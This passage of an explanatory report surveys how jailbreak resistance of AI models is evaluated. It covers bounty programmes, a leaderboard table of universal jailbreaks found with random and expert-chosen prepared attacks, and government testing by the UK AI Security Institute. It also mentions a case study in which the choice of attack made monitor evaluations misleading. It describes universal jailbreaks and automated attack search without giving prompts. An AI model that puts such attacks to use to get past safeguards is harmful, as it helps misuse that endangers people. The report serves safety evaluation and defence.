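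The previous cascade shows the risk of relying on a bounty programme alone. No participant found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. They thank the UK and US government testing institutes and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not say who found these jailbreaks.

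The footnote gives no comparable information about the production system. An operator therefore knows only that the bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for that system, and can't assume that the experts who broke its predecessor would also have failed to break it.

### Prepared attacks on deployed models

The FAR.AI leaderboard shows how much skill can matter even when the attacker can't adapt. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, all fixed in advance. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful questions in at least one field.

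| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Having an expert tester choose the attacks raised the share that were universal from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. The tester did not tailor the attacks to either model.

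If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The attacks came from a pool of more than 100 million possible combinations, so a 0.3% success rate would mean that roughly 300,000 of them work. Timm and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be secure.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, presents a case study in which the choice of attack undermined claims that a monitor was reliable (*Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, November 2026).

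### Government tests

Government testers have more time and expertise than most researchers who publish benchmarks, and they often work with the developers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although some models and types of request now took more expert time to jailbreak. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts the increase at about 40-fold, from minutes to hours. AISI also reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic.

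In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, it reported on the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's testers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn tasks in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Finding it took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

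OpenAI put much more effort into testing GPT-5.6, which it released in July. It used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also tightened the cybersecurity safeguards for the largest version, Sol, so that they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

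AISI still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbroken model could carry out long hacking tasks and seemed to lose none of its ability on public benchmarks. These jailbreaks are worse for the defender than the disguises Anthropic studied, which reduced the model's accuracy. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

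FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol that same month using prepared attacks. The two results are consistent because FAR.AI tested the released version, after OpenAI's fixes. But an operator who saw only the leaderboard would not have known that experts had repeatedly broken earlier versions of the same safeguards within hours.

AISI depends on developers for access to models before release. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI can still test a model once it is on sale, but by then attackers can use it too.
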